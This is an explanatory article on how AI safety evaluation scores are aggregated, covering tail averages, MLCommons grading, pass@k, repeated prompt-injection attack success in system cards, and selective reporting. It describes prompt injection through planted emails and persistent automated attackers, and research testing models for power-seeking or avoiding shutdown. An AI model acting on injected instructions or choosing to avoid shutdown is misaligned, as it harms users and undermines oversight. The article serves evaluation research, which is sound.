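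Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, shows how much the one real swap changed the ranking. It is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A single swapped pair among 11 models gives 0.964. Changing the tail from the worst 5% to the worst 10% or the worst 2.5% also gave 0.964. Removing either the Anthropic or the Google judge gave 0.891, which corresponds to three swapped pairs. The choice of judges thus mattered more to the ranking than the choice between mean and tail.

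The researchers also claim that the tail separates models much more clearly than the mean does. The absolute gaps are larger, with tail averages spanning 6.7 units and means spanning 2.0, but the relative gaps are smaller. The highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is about five times the lowest. Absolute gaps are also a poor guide if the uncertainty grows with them, and here it grows faster. The tail averages are spread 3.4 times as widely as the means, but their intervals are 3 to 13 times as wide, depending on the model.

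The separation that Abhishek and colleagues see in the tail also comes partly from their choice of a log scale. They also report results on the original scale from 0 to 1, where the tail averages run from 0.77 to just under 1, while the means run from 0.10 to 0.61. They give this bunching of the tail averages near 1 as their reason for using logarithms, which is fair.

The tail average still has a use. Abhishek and colleagues recommend it for ruling out models whose tail risk exceeds a set tolerance, which is a more modest use than ranking. For these 11 models, however, a cut-off on the mean could produce almost any shortlist that the tail average could. The only exception is a tolerance between 3.50 and 3.78, which would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two scores overlap because the mean includes the worst prompts. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half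 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk and about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

### MLCommons changes its rule

MLCommons, an organisation in which companies and academics develop shared benchmarks, has used both a worst-category rule and an average. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes the earlier version, which had seven hazard categories, such as hate, violent crimes, and suicide and self-harm. MLCommons gave each category one of five grades, from low risk to high risk, by comparing the percentage of unsafe replies with that of a reference model. The overall grade was the worst of the seven.

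The working group considered using the most frequent grade or the highest one, but chose the lowest "to minimize the risk that we overstate the safety" of the systems. Of the 13 anonymized models it tested, five received an overall grade of high risk. Three of those were high risk in every category, while the other two received that overall grade because of their results in only some categories.

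Pooling would have been a poor choice for that version of the MLCommons benchmark because 27,250 of its 43,090 prompts (63%) were about hate, mainly because the designers had filled in templates with the names of many different groups. The worst-category rule ignores the number of prompts, but it is vulnerable to grading errors, which were common. When people checked 660 replies that the automatic grader had marked unsafe, they agreed with it on only 358. MLCommons warned against treating these early grades as meaningful evidence about safety.

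*AILuminate*, which introduced version 1.0 of the benchmark, instead defines the overall score as the percentage of violating replies across all 12 hazard categories together. Since each category has the same number of prompts, this equals a plain average of the category rates. A system is "Good" overall if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference system, "Very Good" at or below 0.5 times, and "Poor" at three times or more. "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.

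Suppose the reference system has a rate of 1% in every category, and a new system has 0.5% in eleven categories and 6% in the twelfth. The new rule grades the new system Good because its overall rate is 0.96%. The old rule would grade it Poor because it produces six times as many violations as the reference in one category. Under the new rule, that category's rate could rise to more than 12% before the system lost its Good grade. Few people would be satisfied with that grade if the twelfth category were advice on weapons of mass destruction.

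The report's section on grading neither mentions the old rule nor explains the change, but there are decent statistical reasons for it. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, show that when one component is clearly the lowest, the sampling error of the minimum is approximately that of the component alone. A worst-category grade would therefore be based on a twelfth of the prompts, and its standard error would be roughly 3.5 times that of the pooled rate if the underlying rates are similar. Even if all 12 categories were equally safe, the worst measured rate would be about 1.6 standard errors too high on average, because it is the worst of 12. Going from seven categories to 12 makes this problem slightly worse. But MLCommons wanted its overall grade to help non-specialists with yes-or-no questions such as whether to release a system,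 and for that purpose hiding a weakness in one category seems a serious drawback, even if the grade is more stable.

MLCommons still publishes a grade for each hazard, so a buyer who prefers the old rule can look for the lowest. The top hazard grade needs some caution because each hazard is tested on a limited number of prompts. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a guide to version 1.1, puts the official test at 1,000 prompts per hazard in each language. Even with no violations in 1,000 prompts, the 3/*n* bound allows a true rate of 0.3%, three times the limit for Excellent. Supporting that grade at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 prompts per hazard with no violations. The overall grade has stronger support, because having no violations across all 12,000 prompts lowers the bound to 0.025%.

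## Scores over repeated attempts

Testing 3,000 different prompts reveals little about what happens when someone sends the same prompt 3,000 times. A user who gets a refusal can try again, and a company whose AI agent handles one refund correctly needs it to handle the next one correctly too. Pass@k and pass^k are the usual rules for these two situations. If a model succeeds at an item with probability *p* on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

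pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A model that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is one minus the chance that at least one fails, so pass^*k* equals one minus pass@*k* with failures counted as successes.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) popularised pass@k and introduced Codex, an early model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and about 70% with 100 attempts. Each problem came with automatic tests, so a programmer could generate 100 programs and keep one that worked. A high pass@k is much less useful without a way to recognise the good attempt. For example, an attacker who can't tell a working recipe for a toxin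 from a wrong one gains little from asking 100 times.

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), in which Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested AI agents on customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Evaluators now use pass^k mainly to measure how dependable agents are. They still use pass@k for code and mathematics. Safety researchers apply the same calculation as pass@k to attacks and call the result attack success at k.

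### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to measure the success rate and put it into the formula, but the result is too low on average. Chen and colleagues used a better method. Suppose a model succeeds on *c* of *n* attempts at an item, and someone picks *k* of those attempts at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible selections, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore:

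estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The estimator is unbiased (right on average) because any *k* of the *n* attempts are a fair sample of *k* attempts. If fewer than *k* attempts fail, every selection of *k* includes a success, so the estimate is 1.

With 20 attempts, two successes and *k* = 10, there are 184,756 ways to select 10 attempts, of which 43,758 contain only failures. The estimated probability of at least one success in 10 attempts is therefore 1 − 0.237 = 0.763. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651.

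If the true rate is exactly 10%, then 0.651 is the right answer and 0.763 is too high. But an evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and another 20 attempts might produce no successes or four. If the true rate is 10% and the whole test is repeated many times, the simple formula averages 0.568, while the estimator averages 0.651. The simple formula's average is too low because unlucky tests lower its result more than lucky ones raise it.

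The matching estimator for pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). An agent that succeeds on 18 of 20 attempts has an estimated pass^10 of 0.237, whereas the simple formula gives 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. So the simple formula makes a model look both harder to attack and more dependable than it is.

Both estimators need at least *k* attempts per item, and preferably many more. If *n* equals *k*, each item's estimate can only be 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

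### How many tries does an attacker get?

Choosing *k* means making an assumption about who will use the model and how. If the harm rate is 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one harmful response grows with repeated attempts just as it does with extra prompts, reaching 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. An attacker with a free account and an automated script might well make 1,000 attempts, so a large *k* is appropriate.

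If an agent has one opportunity to take an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's only copy of a database, the relevant value is *k* = 1, because the company can't discard a bad attempt and keep a good one. By the expected-harm calculation, a developer with 10,000 such agents should still expect about ten deletions if each agent has a 0.1% chance of causing one. For routine work that has to go right every time, pass^k is the natural rule, with *k* set to the number of consecutive jobs the customer depends on.

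Attackers can rarely make unlimited attempts without risking detection, though. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes its tests with 200 attempts per scenario as "deliberately permissive", partly because repeated attempts make detection more likely. In a simple model, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failure the provider permanently bans the attacker with probability *d*. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* = 0.1% and *d* = 1%, it is 9.1%, about the same as with 100 attempts and no risk of a ban. For a developer that can estimate its detection rate, 1/*d* is therefore a reasonable starting point for *k*. If banned attackers can open new accounts, *k* should be higher.

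An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in content that an agent will read, such as an email. Anthropic notes that the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Each copy is another attempt, and the inbox's owner may never notice it.

### When the formula goes wrong

The simple formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt's result doesn't affect another's. Evaluators often break the first assumption by pooling different items. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a coding agent in 40 scenarios, with 200 prompt injection attempts in each. Overall, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had that success rate, the chance of all 200 attempts failing in any scenario would be less than one in a million, but they all failed in nine of the 40. Some scenarios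 were easy to break and others very hard, like the nine prompts on which model B never gave a harmful reply.

When items differ in difficulty, applying the formula to a pooled success rate always overstates pass@k and understates pass^k. GPT-4o's 61% success rate on the retail tasks would imply a pass^8 of 2% if all the tasks were equally hard for it, but its actual pass^8 was 25%. Estimating pass@k or pass^k for each item and then averaging the results avoids this error.

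Dependence between attempts is harder to fix. If an attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and the formula understates the danger. Five independent attempts with an 8% chance each have a 34% chance of at least one success, whereas PRISM Eval's tool reached 78% by refining its prompts.

Copies of the same attack are dependent in a different way. If an email fails to fool an agent in one inbox, it will probably fail in most of the others, so the chance of at least one success in a thousand inboxes is lower than the formula gives. But if the email does work, it may work in hundreds of inboxes at once, which makes a success more damaging.

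### Attack success in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on repeated attacks. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, after one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* puts attack success for Opus 4.5 at 4.7% after one attempt and 63.0% after 100. VentureBeat labels the first figure as a coding result, but the card's coding table gives 0.3% and 0.7%, so both figures probably come from the Gray Swan benchmark. If every attempt in every scenario had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be 99%. The lower figure of 63.0% again suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. VentureBeat found no published figures at 100 or 200 attempts for the OpenAI models in its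 comparison.

The card also has results at one and 200 attempts from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. When Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting), attack success was 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17.7% and 70.0%. Opus 4.5 is clearly more robust on both measures, but Sonnet 4.5's rate is about 59 times as high at one attempt and only seven times as high at 200.

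Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows the same narrowing. In tests where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. For Mythos Preview, the figures were 0.43% and 21.43%. The difference between the models was therefore 41-fold with one attempt but less than fourfold with 200. A company that had seen only the single-attempt figure for Mythos Preview might be willing to let it read untrusted web pages, and might become less willing after seeing the figure for 200 attempts.

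Extra safeguards can also look good at one attempt and useless at 200. In the Opus 4.5 card, computer-use safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% at one attempt, but the rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% at 200. The Mythos Preview card shows a similar reversal for Sonnet 4.6, from 12.0% to 8.0% at one attempt but from 42.9% to 50.0% at 200. These increases are probably noise. The 200-attempt percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, so each increase most likely comes from a single scenario. Even so, the safeguards did little to stop a persistent attacker in these cases.

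The Fable 5.1 card uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The order is the same in every column. The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reported.

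Fable 5.1's figures are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate per attempt would be about 0.02% to 0.16%, or a 0.3% to 2.4% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

Results from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable even when *k* is fixed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the earlier version. The September figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results.

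### Do the models change places?

Some models change places in the Fable 5.1 card when the score switches from the share of successful attempts to the share of scenarios where at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The table shows three such pairs, all with extended thinking. The probes are filters that check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
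|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, no probes | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use, no probes | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | Fable 5.1 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | Sonnet 5 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | Fable 5 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | Opus 5 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

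Every reversal in the table depends on a single scenario, so none is good evidence that one model is safer under one rule and more dangerous under the other. In the first pair, Fable 5.1 failed twice in two scenarios, while Opus 5 failed five times in one scenario, a difference Anthropic treats as noise.

The last pair shows a more serious problem with a large *k*. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5 nearly twice as often as against Opus 5, but each model had at least one successful attack in almost every scenario, so counting those scenarios can't distinguish the two. With a small *k*, two fairly robust models can instead both score close to zero. Reporting scores at several values of *k* avoids having to guess in advance which values will show a difference.

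The ranking of the two models depended far more on the quality of the attempts than on the choice between these two scores. Anthropic ran the coding test with two versions of the attacker Shade, keeping the 40 scenarios and the 200 attempts the same. Without probes, the older version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Opus 5, which made Opus 5 look more than three times as robust. The newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer, reversed the ranking, succeeding in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% on Opus 5.

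Part of the explanation is that Fable 5.1 isn't always the model under attack. When a request looks like hacking, separate filters send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests with the older attacker and about 64% with the newer one, and every successful attack came through it. The scores are therefore a fairly good measure of the product that customers use, but they provide little information about Fable 5.1 itself. An attack success rate at 200 attempts is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also specifies the attacker and the system.

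### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, varies the required success rate instead of the number of attempts. It measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success probability against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon, defined the same way, is shorter because models do worse on longer tasks.

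In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The order reversed at the 80% threshold, with 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5's success rate declined more gradually as tasks got longer, so it did relatively well on long tasks and relatively poorly on short ones. The reversal could be noise, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. METR has since revised its tasks, and newer models can do much longer ones, so these figures are useful only as an example of how the threshold affects the ranking.

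The 80% horizon is closer than the 50% horizon to what an employer needs. If attempts are independent, a model with an 80% chance at a task completes it three times in a row 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a model with a 50% chance. For a dangerous capability, even the 50% horizon may understate the risk, because an attacker with five tries at a 50% chance succeeds at least once 97% of the time.

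These calculations apply only if a 50% success rate means that the model has a 50% chance of completing each task. It could also mean that the model always completes half of the tasks of that length and never completes the other half. Retrying would then not help, and an employer who knew which tasks the model could complete could rely on it completely for those. Repeated attempts at each task would show which description is more accurate.

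### Forecasting failures that the test didn't find

Developers often want to know how a model will behave across far more requests than they can test. An evaluation may have 1,000 queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate from evaluation results towards behavior at deployment scale.

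Scores over repeated attempts start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that gets a refusal on every attempt in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of 0.01%. Even when no reply in a test shows the behaviour, these small probabilities can show how likely the worst queries are to produce it, which pass-or-fail results leave out.

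Jones and colleagues next estimate how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

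Each time the number of queries rises tenfold, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the line gives a worst elicitation probability of 0.01% for 100 queries and 0.1% for 1,000. The values of −ln *p* are then 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of 0.56%, and once more gives 3.89 for 100,000 queries, or about 2%. An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries would therefore predict that a deployment with 100,000 will include one that draws out the behaviour about once in every 50 attempts.

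The researchers forecast three quantities from this line. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries above some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers every query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*)

Attack success at k can be calculated with a different probability for each attempt, which avoids the mistake of pooling unequal items. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk of a behaviour can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit it.

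In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write queries asking for instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, then measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk from any single query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

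An error of a factor of 50 is large, but these probabilities can vary over many orders of magnitude. The method also underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which is somewhat reassuring because an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

The advantage over the simpler method was greater for behaviour frequency. When the researchers forecast how many queries would be likely to produce a high-information keyword from the harmful answer, their average error was 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude (a factor of six to seven), compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. For aggregate risk from tests of 1,000 queries, their error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

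Measuring the probability of one specific answer takes little compute, but a real attacker would accept any working instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 replies per query and checked each for a substance-specific keyword. The method's predictions of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

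The researchers also tested for misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They used multiple-choice questions and gave the model 100,000 sets of instructions. When no instructions in the test had raised the chance of the misaligned answer above 50%, the average error for worst-query risk was 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the simpler method. The improvement is modest, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

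A developer could use such forecasts to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred, but they are too imprecise to decide whether a model passes when it is close to the pass mark. The line depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the forecasts, like the 3/*n* bound, don't cover an attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

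## Choosing the rule after seeing the results

An evaluator with saved replies can calculate the mean, the worst case, several tail averages and attack success at every *k* up to 200, then decide which to publish. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts this late choice of aggregation method among the "researcher degrees of freedom", the defensible choices an evaluator can make about scoring and analysis. A late choice can mislead by rewarding lucky results, which more data would fix, but it can also change what the evaluation measures, a problem that remains however much data is collected.

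### Selection on noise

Suppose a model is too harmful to pass under any of five rules, but random error in the scores gives it a 5% chance of passing under each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes under at least one rule is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A developer who calculates all five scores and reports the best one more than quadruples the risk of a false pass.

Scores calculated from the same replies tend to be correlated, which makes the problem smaller. With five perfectly correlated scores, the risk would stay at 5%. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each simulation tested two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, and their average. At least one of the three tests was significant at the 5% level in 9.5% of the simulations, compared with the 14.3% expected from three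 independent tests.

The standard correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of rules. With five rules and a permitted rate of 5%, the evaluator requires enough evidence under each rule to cut the chance of a lucky pass to 1%. The chance of at least one lucky pass is then 4.9% if the errors are independent, and at most 5% however they are correlated, but a safe model needs a longer test to pass.

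Simmons and colleagues rejected this kind of correction for psychology because nobody knows how many analyses a researcher could have tried. Their objection is weaker when an evaluator chooses from a short published list of rules. But the weights, the share of results in the tail and *k* can all take many values, and if an evaluator is free to adjust them, there is no obvious number of rules to correct for.

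A larger test also reduces the noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines the same effect in selection among models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%. The paper estimates that their scores were 0.9 points too high, because whoever tops a noisy ranking has probably been lucky. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The inflation is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would about halve it.

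### Choosing the question by its answer

The ten-prompt example contained no noise, yet model B passed on the mean (0.04) and failed on the worst prompt (0.40). If B's developer picks the mean because it gives a pass, announcing that pass misleads readers who wanted to know whether any prompt is dangerous, and no correction for the number of rules will fix this. The correction requires stronger evidence that the mean is below 0.10, but the mean really is below 0.10, so the developer can always get that evidence by running more attempts.

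Zhu and Zhang (2026) give a real example in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They asked a language model to rank ten candidate solutions, sent 100 identical requests again the next day, and scored the agreement between the rankings in three ways.

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole ranking identical | 78% |
| Same candidate in first place | 95% |
| Pairs of candidates in the same order | 98.6% |

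With a pass mark of 90%, the model would fail on the first measure and pass on the other two. Repeating the test 100,000 times would make each figure more precise, but the three would still differ, because swapping two neighbours makes the whole ranking count as a mismatch while changing only one of its 45 pairs. Zhu and Zhang had committed in advance to the whole-ranking measure, with a required agreement of 99%, so they reported a failure. They point out that either of the other measures would have supported a claim of near-stability.

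The gap between results can be much wider. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people would share a social media post. Predicting whether a post would reach ten shares gave an accuracy close to 100%. Predicting the number of shares, with the same data and the same type of model, explained only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach ten shares, so a model can do very well on the first task by nearly always predicting that a post won't. A researcher who tried both could honestly publish the first as a success and forget the second.

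### Forking paths

Researchers can do this without acting in bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the best analysis, combined with the researcher's wish for a significant result. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers who excluded suspiciously fast responses had set the limit anywhere from 100 to 300 milliseconds, or had used a percentage or a number of standard deviations instead. Any of these limits is defensible, so a researcher can easily settle on the one that gives a significant result and believe it was the right one all along.

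To show how far this can go, they ran an experiment with real students and found that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.04). The statistics were correct, but the first version of their write-up left out a third song, many other questions and the fact that they had checked the results after about every ten participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

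"False-Positive Psychology" reports simulations in which a researcher could choose between measures, add participants after a disappointing first test, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four freedoms, the researcher found at least one significant result in 60.7% of datasets that contained no effect.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choosing an analysis after seeing the data is a problem even if the researcher performs only one, rather than trying several and keeping the best. The researcher chooses the analysis that seems to suit the data. With different data, they would have chosen a different analysis for equally good reasons, and it too might have produced a significant result. Because they never see the analyses they would have run on other data, they don't feel that they are making a choice.

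The two models from the ten-prompt example show how this could happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose each has its own evaluator and the pass mark is 0.10. Model A's evaluator notices that the failures are spread evenly over the prompts. To show readers that the model has no special weak spot, the evaluator reports the score of the worst prompt, which is 0.05 and passes. Model B's evaluator notices that nine of the ten prompts never produce harm and wonders whether repeated attempts would change that. This evaluator reports the average chance of harm within ten attempts, which is 0.099 and also passes. Both evaluators calculated a single score, picked a rule that sounds demanding and had an honest reason for it. But if both had used the same rule, whichever of the two it was, one of the models would have failed.

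Evaluators may not notice that they have a rule to choose. Hofman and colleagues asked six doctoral students in machine learning to write down their measures of success before building a model. Some forgot to specify whether they would report results for each class of outcome or average over the classes. One of them added the type of average after training the model. In a blog post about this study, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman suspects that most selective reporting in machine learning happens in this unplanned way, because people try harder for results they are invested in.

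### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model there and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. These developers were choosing among models rather than rules, but selection can mislead in the same two ways.

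Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The team also simulated the gain from picking the best of many versions, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

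In its response, Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. In its own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and this gain fell towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also promised that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

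Arena has the stronger argument about luck, as long as the fresh votes arrive before people act on the score. The identical copies had margins of about ±21 points. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high on average, and more votes would steadily shrink that error.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes this luck from choosing a version that really is better, and adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is fair, but even with fresh votes, the ranking partly reflects how many versions each developer tried, because a developer who enters one version competes against the best of a rival's 27. Singh and colleagues also note that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

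Outsiders usually can't correct for hidden attempts, because they don't know how many there were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many versions a developer could have tried before a published lead would stop being significant. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, though, hidden attempts were rarely the main problem, because 391 of 394 leads over the next model down were too small to be significant even if the developer had tried only one version.

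### The case for choosing later

The case for letting evaluators choose the rule after seeing the results has three premises. First, the model's replies are the same whenever the evaluator picks the rule. Second, anyone can check the reasons for a rule, and a good reason is just as good if someone thinks of it late. Third, results reveal failures that nobody foresaw, so an evaluator who has seen them is better able to choose. If all three premises are right, committing to a rule in advance only makes evaluators worse informed.

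Choosing the rule after seeing the results changes how much a reader can learn from a reported pass, even though it doesn't change the replies or the mean of 0.04. Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and each rule passes 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. A pass under a rule fixed in advance should make the reader 95% confident that the model is safe. If the developer reported the best result from five independent rules, nearly every safe model would pass, but so would 22.6% of unsafe ones, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 82%.

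The developer's selection matters even in the Bayesian calculation above, which doesn't use the Neyman–Pearson approach of rating tests by how often they would go wrong in repeated use. Some critics object to judging an analysis by what the researcher would have done with other data, and Rubin (2017) considers abandoning the Neyman–Pearson approach in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*. Gelman and Loken, who are sympathetic to researchers who say "we found what we found", reply that a Bayesian analysis should use all the data, including the comparisons the researcher doesn't highlight.

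Publishing every reply is a good answer to the worry about when the rule was chosen, because readers can then calculate all five scores and the developer's choice of headline score hides nothing. Simmons and colleagues doubt that readers would take the trouble, but one regulator or critic who does may be enough. The published replies must cover all runs and all versions, since otherwise the developer could still choose favorable ones to report.

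Good reasons often support more than one rule, as concern about risk did in the ten-prompt example, and this weakens the premise about reasons. Formal criteria can also favor different rules. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares taking the mean over several prompts with taking the maximum. The maximum separated scores from random guessing more clearly in 80% of comparisons, partly because the maximum of a set of scores can't be lower than their mean. The mean tracked a model's progress during training more faithfully in 58% of comparisons and ranked models slightly more consistently. An evaluator could therefore justify either rule with a respectable criterion.

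Sometimes, however, only one rule fits the decision, so it hardly matters when the evaluator chose it. Zhu and Zhang recommend matching the measure to its use. A company whose software uses only a judge's top choice should care whether that choice is stable, and can ignore swaps lower in the ranking. Readers can also check whether a developer applies its reasons consistently. A developer that reported attack success at 200 attempts for three models in a row, then at one attempt for the next, should explain the change.

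The premise about unforeseen failures is the hardest to answer. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance, and that registration hardly seems possible for most of their projects. An evaluator who discovers that a model gives harmful replies mainly in Welsh would be foolish to ignore the finding because the plan mentioned only the overall mean.

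But the discovery may be luck. Suppose a model has the same 2% harm rate in each of 40 languages, and the evaluator tries 50 prompts in each. The chance that at least one language will show a rate of 8% or more is about 51%. The best response is to report the finding as unplanned and test the model on new Welsh prompts. Gelman and Loken recommend such a follow-up wherever new data are easy to get, with the analysis fixed in advance the second time. They cite the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues, who found a large, significant effect. When Nosek's team repeated the study, with an estimated 99% chance of finding the effect again, they got p = 0.59.

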